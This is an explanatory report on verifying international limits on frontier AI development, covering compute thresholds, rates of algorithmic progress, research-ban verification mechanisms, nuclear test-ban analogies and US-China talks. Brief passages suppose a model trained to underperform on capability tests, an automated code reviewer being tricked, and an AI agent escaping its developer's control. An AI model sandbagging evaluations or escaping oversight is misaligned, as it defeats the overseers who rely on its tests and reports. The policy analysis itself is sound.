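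The two results differ in strength. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 13 of those used fewer than eight H100s. The innovations without a figure tended to take more computation, with ten of the 13 exceeding 10^22 FLOP compared with two of the other 23, so the true share below eight H100s may be less than half. The result for operations covers all 36 innovations, and 18 of them took 10^21 FLOP or less. But those 18 include nine with negligible totals, some of which researchers could test only on hundreds of chips at once.

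Barnett lists other reasons why his figures may be too low. He counted only the published experiments, not the failed attempts before them or the later work showing that the ideas held up in bigger models. He also left out reinforcement learning methods and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably have designed smaller experiments, so a limit might have blocked fewer ideas than his figures imply.

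Experiments are also getting bigger. The number of operations used for an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations with negligible totals, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. If these trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Such a cluster would draw roughly a megawatt, about a tenth of the power draw of clusters that satellites can reliably find. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as laws on research.

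### Ways to verify a ban on research

Scher, Barnett's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, has studied how to verify such laws. He starts from the draft treaty he co-wrote in 2025, which would control chips and require each party to prohibit and prevent certain research. The two parts depend on each other, because better algorithms would otherwise make up for a shortage of chips.

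He does not specify which research the treaty should ban, so his study is useful for other proposals too, but verification depends heavily on how the banned research is defined. Inspectors could check a ban on all new training more easily than a ban on ideas "likely to advance" the most capable models, because the second ban would require them to predict where an idea might lead.

Scher describes 28 mechanisms in four groups, and ranks those within each group by an informal comparison of costs and benefits.

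| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations that might break the ban | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, advance review of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training for new methods, monitoring of inference, lists of approved models |
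| The spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Protecting algorithms and data, keeping AI systems that can do AI research from spreading |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last group, would give other states more confidence by making violations less likely rather than by producing evidence, so they are not verification in the usual sense.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, along with rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Both methods have a long record in other fields, but a lack of reports from either is no assurance of compliance.

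For declared organisations, he prefers automated methods. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only signs of banned research, so that human inspectors would not see the rest. Similar software could examine the requests people make to the company's models. The inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Monitoring requests would also require access to nearly every relevant cluster, since a few unmonitored chips are enough to run a capable model.

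Another of his preferred methods relies on some ideas proving useful only at large scale. If a secret team found a better training method on a few hidden chips, it would want a large cluster to build a frontier model with that method, and inspectors under the draft treaty would be monitoring nearly all large clusters. They could review the code for each large training run and ask about any method not already known. They might miss the discovery but still prevent its most dangerous use. This would not work if the team had a large enough cluster of its own, or if the method needed so little compute that a small cluster was enough.

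Focusing on researchers could help inspectors somewhat. Scher estimates that plausibly tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development, though estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. The United States had only about 50 good nuclear weapons designers in the late 1980s, but inspectors could still realistically keep in contact with tens of thousands of people. Scher also guesses that outlawing the research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this speculative, and it would not apply to a government that secretly ordered its own scientists to continue.

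This advantage may not last, because AI companies are trying to automate their researchers' work. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people without the same legal and moral objections. But an AI system on a hidden computer cannot defect or tell a friend what it is doing. Once such systems can do the research alone, a secret project needs only chips. Scher therefore considers unknown data centers the hardest problem for verification.

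Scher warns that governments could abuse several of these mechanisms to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or spy on people well beyond the treaty's purpose. This risk is small for whistleblower channels but much greater for search warrants, monitored computers and compulsory review before publication, with which even well-meaning officials could damage research that the treaty allows. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban.

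### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear safeguards can tolerate the spread of design knowledge because a design is useless without fissile material, which inspectors know how to track. A better AI algorithm also needs hardware, but it reduces the amount required. If a new method halves the compute needed for a dangerous capability, a violator can reach that capability with half as many chips, even though the number of chips inspectors have recorded stays the same.

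Nuclear weapon designers have also learned to use fissile material more efficiently. One American designer quoted by MacKenzie attributes most of a hundredfold increase in efficiency since 1945 to boosting, which adds fusion fuel to a fission bomb. But designers needed nuclear tests to perfect boosting, and no design has removed the need for fissile material. Nobody knows the minimum compute a given AI capability requires.

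AI methods also spread more freely than bomb designs. The American government began classifying bomb designs when nearly all the expertise was in its own wartime project. The 36 innovations Barnett studied came from companies and universities in seven countries, and he could study them because their inventors had published the details. Frontier companies now keep some methods secret, but Scher thinks open research may be only several months behind. He also notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

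A born-secret rule for AI would therefore have to cover thousands of civilian researchers in many countries. It could also backfire, as happened in the *Progressive* case, because a published list of forbidden topics would reveal which ideas governments considered powerful. States hesitated to list the Novichok agents because of the same risk.

Tacit skill probably slows newcomers to AI as it slowed new nuclear powers, since experienced researchers can better judge which small experiments are worth expanding. But the skill should be easier to acquire in private. Nuclear designers learned from a limited number of very expensive tests, which destroyed the nearest instruments and which other countries could often detect. An AI researcher can try an idea in an afternoon, record every step and repeat it the next day, with nothing visible from outside. Much of the skill also ends up in software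 that others can download, just as the skill of running PCR was built into a machine. If AI systems take over the research, judgment that once took a designer ten years to learn could be copied as a file.

The computer modeling banned by Section T resembles AI research more closely than bomb blueprints do. Both kinds of work are done on ordinary computers and have plausible innocent explanations. However, after a successful simulation Iran would still have needed enough uranium for a bomb, and inspectors were measuring its uranium. It is less certain that an AI developer would still need a large cluster after a successful experiment, though as long as developers do, inspectors have a second chance to catch the violation.

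## How quickly does algorithmic progress outdate a compute limit?

Inspectors have that second chance only while training a dangerous model takes more compute than a hidden site can supply. Algorithmic progress reduces the required compute each year, so a limit that covers every dangerous training run today will eventually miss some. How soon this happens depends on the rate of progress, which published estimates put at anywhere from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

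### Measuring the rate

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it by comparing models whose compute, release date and performance they know. They work out how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one.

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trained on:

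L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. They then let N and D count for more each year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text than they really were. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises their finding that, across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is about 2.7-fold a year, which researchers usually round to 3.

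Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the lead author, tried a different method a year later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, because these share methods and data. They then measured how fast b rose among the most capable models, and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

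The range around that figure is 1-fold to 50-fold, largely because only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to estimate k. Two of them imply rates of 4-fold and 5-fold, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Extra compute seemed to improve the Llama 3.1 models less, so the equation attributes more of the overall progress to better methods. Ho and his co-authors distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

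In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it, which he calls catch-up progress. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year according to the median line and 60-fold according to a weighted average.

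Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and a critic argued in the comments that this spread made the method unreliable. The critic suspected that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute had distorted the results. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. The critic then withdrew that explanation and agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up. Scher's own estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

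Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the goal is achievable and can distil the first model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The catch-up rate is therefore the better guide for an agreement meant to keep an existing capability from spreading. If the agreement is meant to prevent a capability that nobody has reached, violators have no stronger model to copy, so the lower estimates are more relevant.

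Ho reviewed the research on algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, but he considers the evidence poor. The estimates mostly miss improvements in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it. The estimates may also be too high if developers train their models to do well on the benchmarks.

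### Gains that appear only at scale

Ho points out that 10-fold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks better training data explains part of the gain. Some improvements may also save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the first explanation by training small models that combined public designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, while newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year, which they attribute partly to their models' small size.

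Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined the effect of model size by removing improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Even after they added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies between 2012 and 2023.

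They then compared the transformer, the basic design of current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for typical large runs in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all improvements. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

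Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small developers have gained much less from new algorithms than large ones. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain the researchers attribute to hardware. Small developers may miss a good idea because its advantage appears only in larger runs. A limit on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress.

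This finding is only partly reassuring for verification, because a hidden project can be large by the standards of this research. Sixteen H100s can perform 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, nearly four times the 2023 level in the extrapolation. A violator with only that many chips could already benefit from both major changes. The finding matters more for future improvements, some of which may work only in runs larger than an agreement allows.

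The extrapolation is also very long, since the models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters and the study covers nothing after 2023. Ho notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that, under a long-term limit on compute, developers might look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

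### From 10^26 FLOP to a hidden site

These rates show how long a limit could last. If a capability now takes C operations, a hidden site can perform S, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the site can reach the capability after

years = ln(C/S) ÷ ln(r)

Suppose the capability takes 10^26 FLOP, which requires about 32 megawatts for 90 days. A site at the 10-megawatt detection floor can do a little under a third of that computation in the same time. The table shows how long algorithmic progress would take to bring the capability within reach of sites of three sizes.

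| Annual rate | 10 MW (10,000 H100s) | 1 MW (1,000 H100s) | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 2.6 years | 7.7 years | 17 years |
| 3-fold (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 13 months | 3.2 years | 6.9 years |
| 6-fold (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 8 months | 1.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold (Scher, median) | 5 months | 15 months | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold (Scher, weighted average) | 3 months | 10 months | 1.9 years |

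The first column assumes that the violator is in a hurry and uses H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s could already complete the 10^26 FLOP run in nine and a half months, and more efficient chips could shorten that. If intelligence agencies could reliably find 1-megawatt sites, however, the limit would last another two years if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, but only another ten months if they improve 16-fold a year.

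The rate of algorithmic progress may also change. A compute limit might slow it, for the reasons Gundlach and colleagues give, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automating AI research could speed it up. The calculation also assumes that the violator knows the best methods. Some of these are company secrets, though a government that broke an agreement might get them from its own companies.

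Progress may be faster for some capabilities than for others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. On four of them, data from earlier models accurately predicted later models' best scores for a given amount of initial training compute. In mathematical reasoning, the best scores for the same compute kept rising. A compute limit might therefore remain effective for years for one skill but become outdated quickly for another. None of the estimates in the table measures a specific dangerous skill such as weapon design.

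Capabilities would keep improving even if everyone obeyed the limit. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year on their capability scale if training compute stayed fixed. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Under a fixed limit, an improvement of that size would take roughly two years instead of one. The estimate assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally.

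Better algorithms also make models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score about threefold a year. A hidden site could therefore run roughly three times as many equally capable AI agents each year without adding or replacing chips.

### Significant quantities and centrifuges

The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium for decades. They have lasted because physics determines the minimum amount of material a chain reaction needs. Skilled designers can make a bomb with less than these quantities, and some critics say they are two to eight times too high. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a compute threshold that was right when states agreed on it would be two to eight times too high after eight months to two years.

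Enrichment plants have changed much more than the amount of uranium in a bomb has. The first large plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The American plant built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War was about 800 metres long. Centrifuges do the same work with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity, in much smaller buildings. Iran built a plant for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain at Fordow.

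The switch from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges is the closest nuclear parallel to algorithmic progress, because centrifuges enriched uranium with less power and in plants that were easier to hide. The nuclear industry took decades to make that switch, whereas AI training would become 50 times more efficient in about three and a half years if its efficiency tripled annually.

Better AI algorithms reduce both the number of chips needed to reach a given capability and the size of the building needed to house them. Inspectors would therefore have to detect smaller diversions from chip records and find smaller sites in satellite images as algorithms improved. Centrifuges, by contrast, did not reduce the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb, so material accountancy at declared sites remained as useful as before.

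### Keeping a limit up to date

States could lower the threshold as methods improve. They would have to divide it by ten about every two years if progress is 3-fold a year, or about every ten months if it is 16-fold. They could write a schedule of reductions into the treaty to avoid repeated negotiations, but they don't know how fast the threshold should fall. Over three years, it would have to fall 4-fold at Patel and Han's rate and about 4,000-fold at Scher's median rate.

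A lower threshold also applies to more people, because small data centers far outnumber large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as more organisations become able to violate the limit. They add that a low enough threshold would make it feasible for a secret factory to produce suitable chips, though they think the factory would still be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

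Starting with a low threshold would give states more time. If the dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP, a limit of 10^24 would still cover it for about four years if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, or 20 months if they improve 16-fold. But that limit would restrict a lot of harmless work from the first day, and it would apply to clusters of a few hundred chips, which satellites can't find. Even a low threshold would eventually fail, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

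Another option is to restrict the research that makes thresholds obsolete. A ban that slowed progress from 3-fold to 1.7-fold a year would double the times in the table's 3-fold row. However, Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how much a ban would slow the decline. A ban would be hard to verify and could require intrusive monitoring of researchers. If Patel and Han are right about the importance of data, it would also have to cover selecting and filtering training text, which any AI company does routinely.

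States could instead limit what models can do, so they wouldn't have to keep adjusting a compute limit. The mechanisms in Scher's study of research bans include testing models for capability gains that their developers can't explain. The work of Zhang and colleagues could provide a baseline for these tests, since a score far above what is normal for a model's declared compute might point to a secret method or undeclared training.

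Capability tests require access to the model, which some developers may consider too sensitive to share. A developer could also train the model to perform badly on the tests. The tests may also come too late, since someone could already have copied the finished model. Inspectors could not test a model if they did not know it existed.

Tests of declared models may be more useful for deciding when to lower a compute threshold. Ho, Denain and colleagues showed with simulated data that their method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But when the pace had not changed, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Governments that relied on it would often have to decide whether to tighten the limit before they knew if progress had accelerated.

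## How much certainty would states demand, and what would they have to reveal?

Arms control negotiators have long had to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should live with, not the results of technical calculations. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. Instead of a complete ban, the two countries signed a treaty with Britain that August that left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

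### Why seismology left doubt

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock registers at about magnitude 4, and the world has more than 10,000 earthquakes of at least that size every year. Seismologists can rule out many of these because they start deeper than anyone could have drilled. They can identify others from the pattern of waves, since an explosion pushes outward in all directions, while in an earthquake rock slips along a fault. In 1963 some events were still ambiguous, and resolving them would have required inspecting the site for signs of drilling or radioactivity.

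To compare the two offers, suppose that 50 seismic events a year in the Soviet Union were ambiguous and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they saw one, three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. A 95% chance would require 22 inspections. Seismologists could estimate how many events were ambiguous, but Washington had to judge whether a 55% chance was enough, and Moscow had to judge whether four more visits were worth the risk of espionage.

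The possibility of muffled explosions made the argument harder to settle. If someone sets off a bomb in a large underground cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls and much less of the energy enters the rock as seismic waves. American scientists demonstrated this effect, called cavity decoupling, in 1966 by exploding a 0.38-kiloton device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been without the cavity. At that ratio, a five-kiloton test would look like an explosion of about 70 tons.

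Hiding a nuclear test in a salt cavity would be difficult in practice. The cavity for a five-kiloton test would have to be roughly 85 metres across, so a violator would have to remove about 330,000 cubic metres of salt without anyone noticing, and then keep radioactive gas from leaking out. Daley describes how opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to cheat this way and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides made real technical claims, but neither derived its standard of proof from the science.

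Daley takes this point from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. In her account, technical evidence limits what anyone can reasonably believe, because instruments have detection limits, evasion takes effort and resources, and false alarm rates can be measured. Politicians and officials then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so "adequate" verification is partly a political decision. They sometimes use real uncertainty to promote an agreement they already favour or to block one they already oppose.

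### Two decades of joint testing

Scientists kept working on the problem while their governments disagreed. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. Over the next two decades, they worked out how countries could share and compare seismic data, and ran worldwide trials that began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Daley writes that their concepts later became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996.

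That system uses a network of about 300 stations that detect sound waves, vibrations and airborne particles from nuclear tests. The stations reveal little about a country beyond its explosions. Baker found no known major failure of the network. He also notes that the treaty is not on track to enter into force, so governments still cannot use its provisions for the on-site inspections they argued about in 1963. Even if the treaty entered into force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection.

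Better sensors have not ended disputes over ambiguous events. In August 1997, some American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Seismologists located the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 km away, and in November the CIA accepted that it had not been nuclear.

Daley sees the scientists' group as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement. He thinks AI would need much shorter testing cycles, because the group took 20 years and could rely on existing arms control institutions. AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers and independent scientists could start with unofficial exercises or parallel ones in each country. They would measure what a monitoring system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

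### How fear of spying can increase the demand for access

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, explores these problems through an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute and let monitors follow it. Each side would get warning of what the other was building, but neither would have its AI capped. Companies would keep records that are hard to alter without detection. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and request managed access if they did not match.

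To check the size of a run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what data passes between them. A rival could use the answers to work out how quickly the host country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national security work. Even a series of brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments. The rival could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. It could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so a government has to consider what others might infer in the future.

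Daley argues that this creates a feedback loop. A government that fears espionage restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Officials and legislators in the other country cite that doubt and demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage. Better monitoring technology may not help, because software that is better at spotting a prohibited run is also better at extracting secrets from the same records.

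Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security explains why states may refuse access. Daley adds that a state can respond to the other side's attempts to limit access by demanding more of it.

The loop is plausible, but he gives no example of an agreement that failed because of the whole sequence. The test-ban talks only partly fit. The United States asked for about 20 inspections a year in 1960, but its demand fell by almost two-thirds over the next three years, partly because seismology was improving. Granting some access can also make it easier to grant more. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range missiles, which mattered more to them.

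To slow the loop, Daley wants monitoring systems that can show whether the host is complying without revealing anything else, a property he calls "filterability". The host should be able to confirm what monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting them to ignore unrelated information. Other researchers have proposed sealed clusters and hashed records to do this. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he says it is still conjecture that a complete system could withstand a hostile government. No such system could limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

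He also wants tests of the ways a state might cheat, with the assumptions agreed and the funding disclosed beforehand. A panel that both countries trust could run the sensitive tests and publish its conclusions and margins of error, but not the details that would help a state evade detection. This would make it harder for opponents to call every hypothetical method of cheating a fatal flaw and for supporters to dismiss methods that work.

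None of this would make states want an agreement if they don't already. Daley assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises and that neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a lead in frontier AI could bring lasting dominance, the leading country would lose its advantage by warning the other country.

### Warning in time

Monitors can correctly detect a violation but do so too late. According to Daley, a system that detects a prohibited training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Nuclear inspectors usually have some time to respond after a state diverts material, but a finished AI model is ready to use and quick to copy.

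Useful warning therefore depends on how long training takes and how long other states need to respond. Suppose a run lasts T days, monitors have the same chance d of noticing it each day, and governments need R days to confirm the violation and stop it. Then

chance of useful warning = 1 − (1 − d)^(T − R)

If a prohibited training run lasts 90 days and monitors have a 1% chance of noticing it each day, they have a 60% chance of noticing it before it ends. If governments need 30 days to respond, the chance of noticing it in time is 45%. A violator with three times as many chips could finish in 30 days and leave no time for a response, although the larger cluster would be easier to notice.

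Thirty days may be optimistic because, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, up to about five days can pass between the first notice of a challenge inspection and entry to the site, and governments would still have to interpret the results and agree on what to do. Shavit's estimate that about 232 inspectors could monitor the world's chips assumes that they only need to catch a training run within 30 days of its end, which would be too late by Daley's standard.

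He proposes having chips report on their work during training and letting inspectors follow up quickly. The parties would also agree on the consequences in advance, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Even then, stopping a run may not undo all the harm, because developers save copies of a model as they train it, and a model that is two-thirds trained may already be useful.

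Late detection still has some value. A government that expects severe punishment may decide not to cheat, even if it would be caught only afterwards. Other countries could also use the time before the resulting model is widely deployed to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences. But neither benefit would satisfy a government that thinks one successful violation could decide the competition.

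### Why the verdicts on AI differ

Baker was cautiously optimistic in 2023. He considered a difficulty manageable if states had adopted a nuclear verification system that worked despite a similar or greater one. For instance, disclosing data center locations might worry governments, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He expected direct inspection costs to be similar to those of nuclear safeguards or lower.

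His conclusion depends on two preparations, neither of which is complete. Researchers must develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets. Governments must also set up a limited verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if they later decide to. He warned that states would probably accept lower costs for verifying AI than for verifying nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority. Presidents have since discussed AI security at summits.

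David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to President Trump, reached the opposite conclusion in September 2026. In a Fox News interview reported in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he argued that the United States could not check whether China honored any AI commitment. "We don't have trust and we can't verify", he said, contrasting this with the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. The lack of trust is a weak reason to think AI is different, since the Americans and Soviets wanted inspections precisely because they did not trust each other. His claim about verification is more serious. It is well supported for private fine-tuning and small research projects, but it is too broad, because satellites can see enormous data centers being built.

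Some in China also have doubts about the United States. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only once the United States had shown that its safety rules worked on its own companies.

In November 2026, 12 Chinese and Western researchers took a position between these two in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They propose turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, these probably combine checks by people and institutions, technical evidence about a model or computation, and monitoring of the underlying hardware. The researchers do not claim that the methods are ready. Some are more mature than others, and finding arrangements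 that both countries accept will take more research, testing and consultation with governments and companies.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they are about different agreements. Baker considered only large training runs on specialised chips, whereas Sacks dismissed commitments of every kind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a "speed limit" on AI progress as a long-term aim, though he admits it would probably be very difficult. To verify such a limit, monitors would have to measure progress itself, including algorithmic improvements that need few chips, which is much harder than monitoring the training runs Baker considered.

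The compute threshold matters as much as the type of agreement. Suppose monitors can find every site with more than 10,000 H100s but none smaller. This monitoring would be adequate for a government worried only about training runs of 10^27 FLOP, but useless to one worried about runs of 10^25 FLOP.

Governments may also demand different chances of detection, because deterring a cheater takes more monitoring when the gain from cheating is larger, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. An official who expects the first country to reach a certain level of AI to dominate the others will therefore demand almost certain detection, while one who expects rivals to catch up within months can accept a much lower chance.

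People would still disagree somewhat even if they all discussed the same rule and the same threshold. Nobody knows whether engineers can make the chip-based methods secure against a government, and people who accept every technical estimate may still disagree about whether China or the United States would comply. But a claim that AI can or cannot be verified leaves out most of what a negotiator needs to know if it doesn't specify the rule and the threshold.

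### The talks between the United States and China

The official talks have not got as far as choosing a threshold. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

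An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into the other country's infrastructure. But it would not verify anything, because the government receiving a message would still have to decide whether to believe it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

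On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges might eventually lead to the kind of joint technical work that Daley recommends, although describing a test to a rival reveals much less than letting the rival test a model.

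Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favored at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as explaining that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

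VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work in practice. Checking compliance would be difficult even with a precise text. An officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is "involved" in a sense, and inspectors could distinguish this from real judgment only by studying how a military makes its decisions, which is among the most useful information an enemy could have.

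United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had set the next formal round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. It counted September's talks between Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng as the first round. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

The US and China have continued to compete over chips during the talks. On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi may meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
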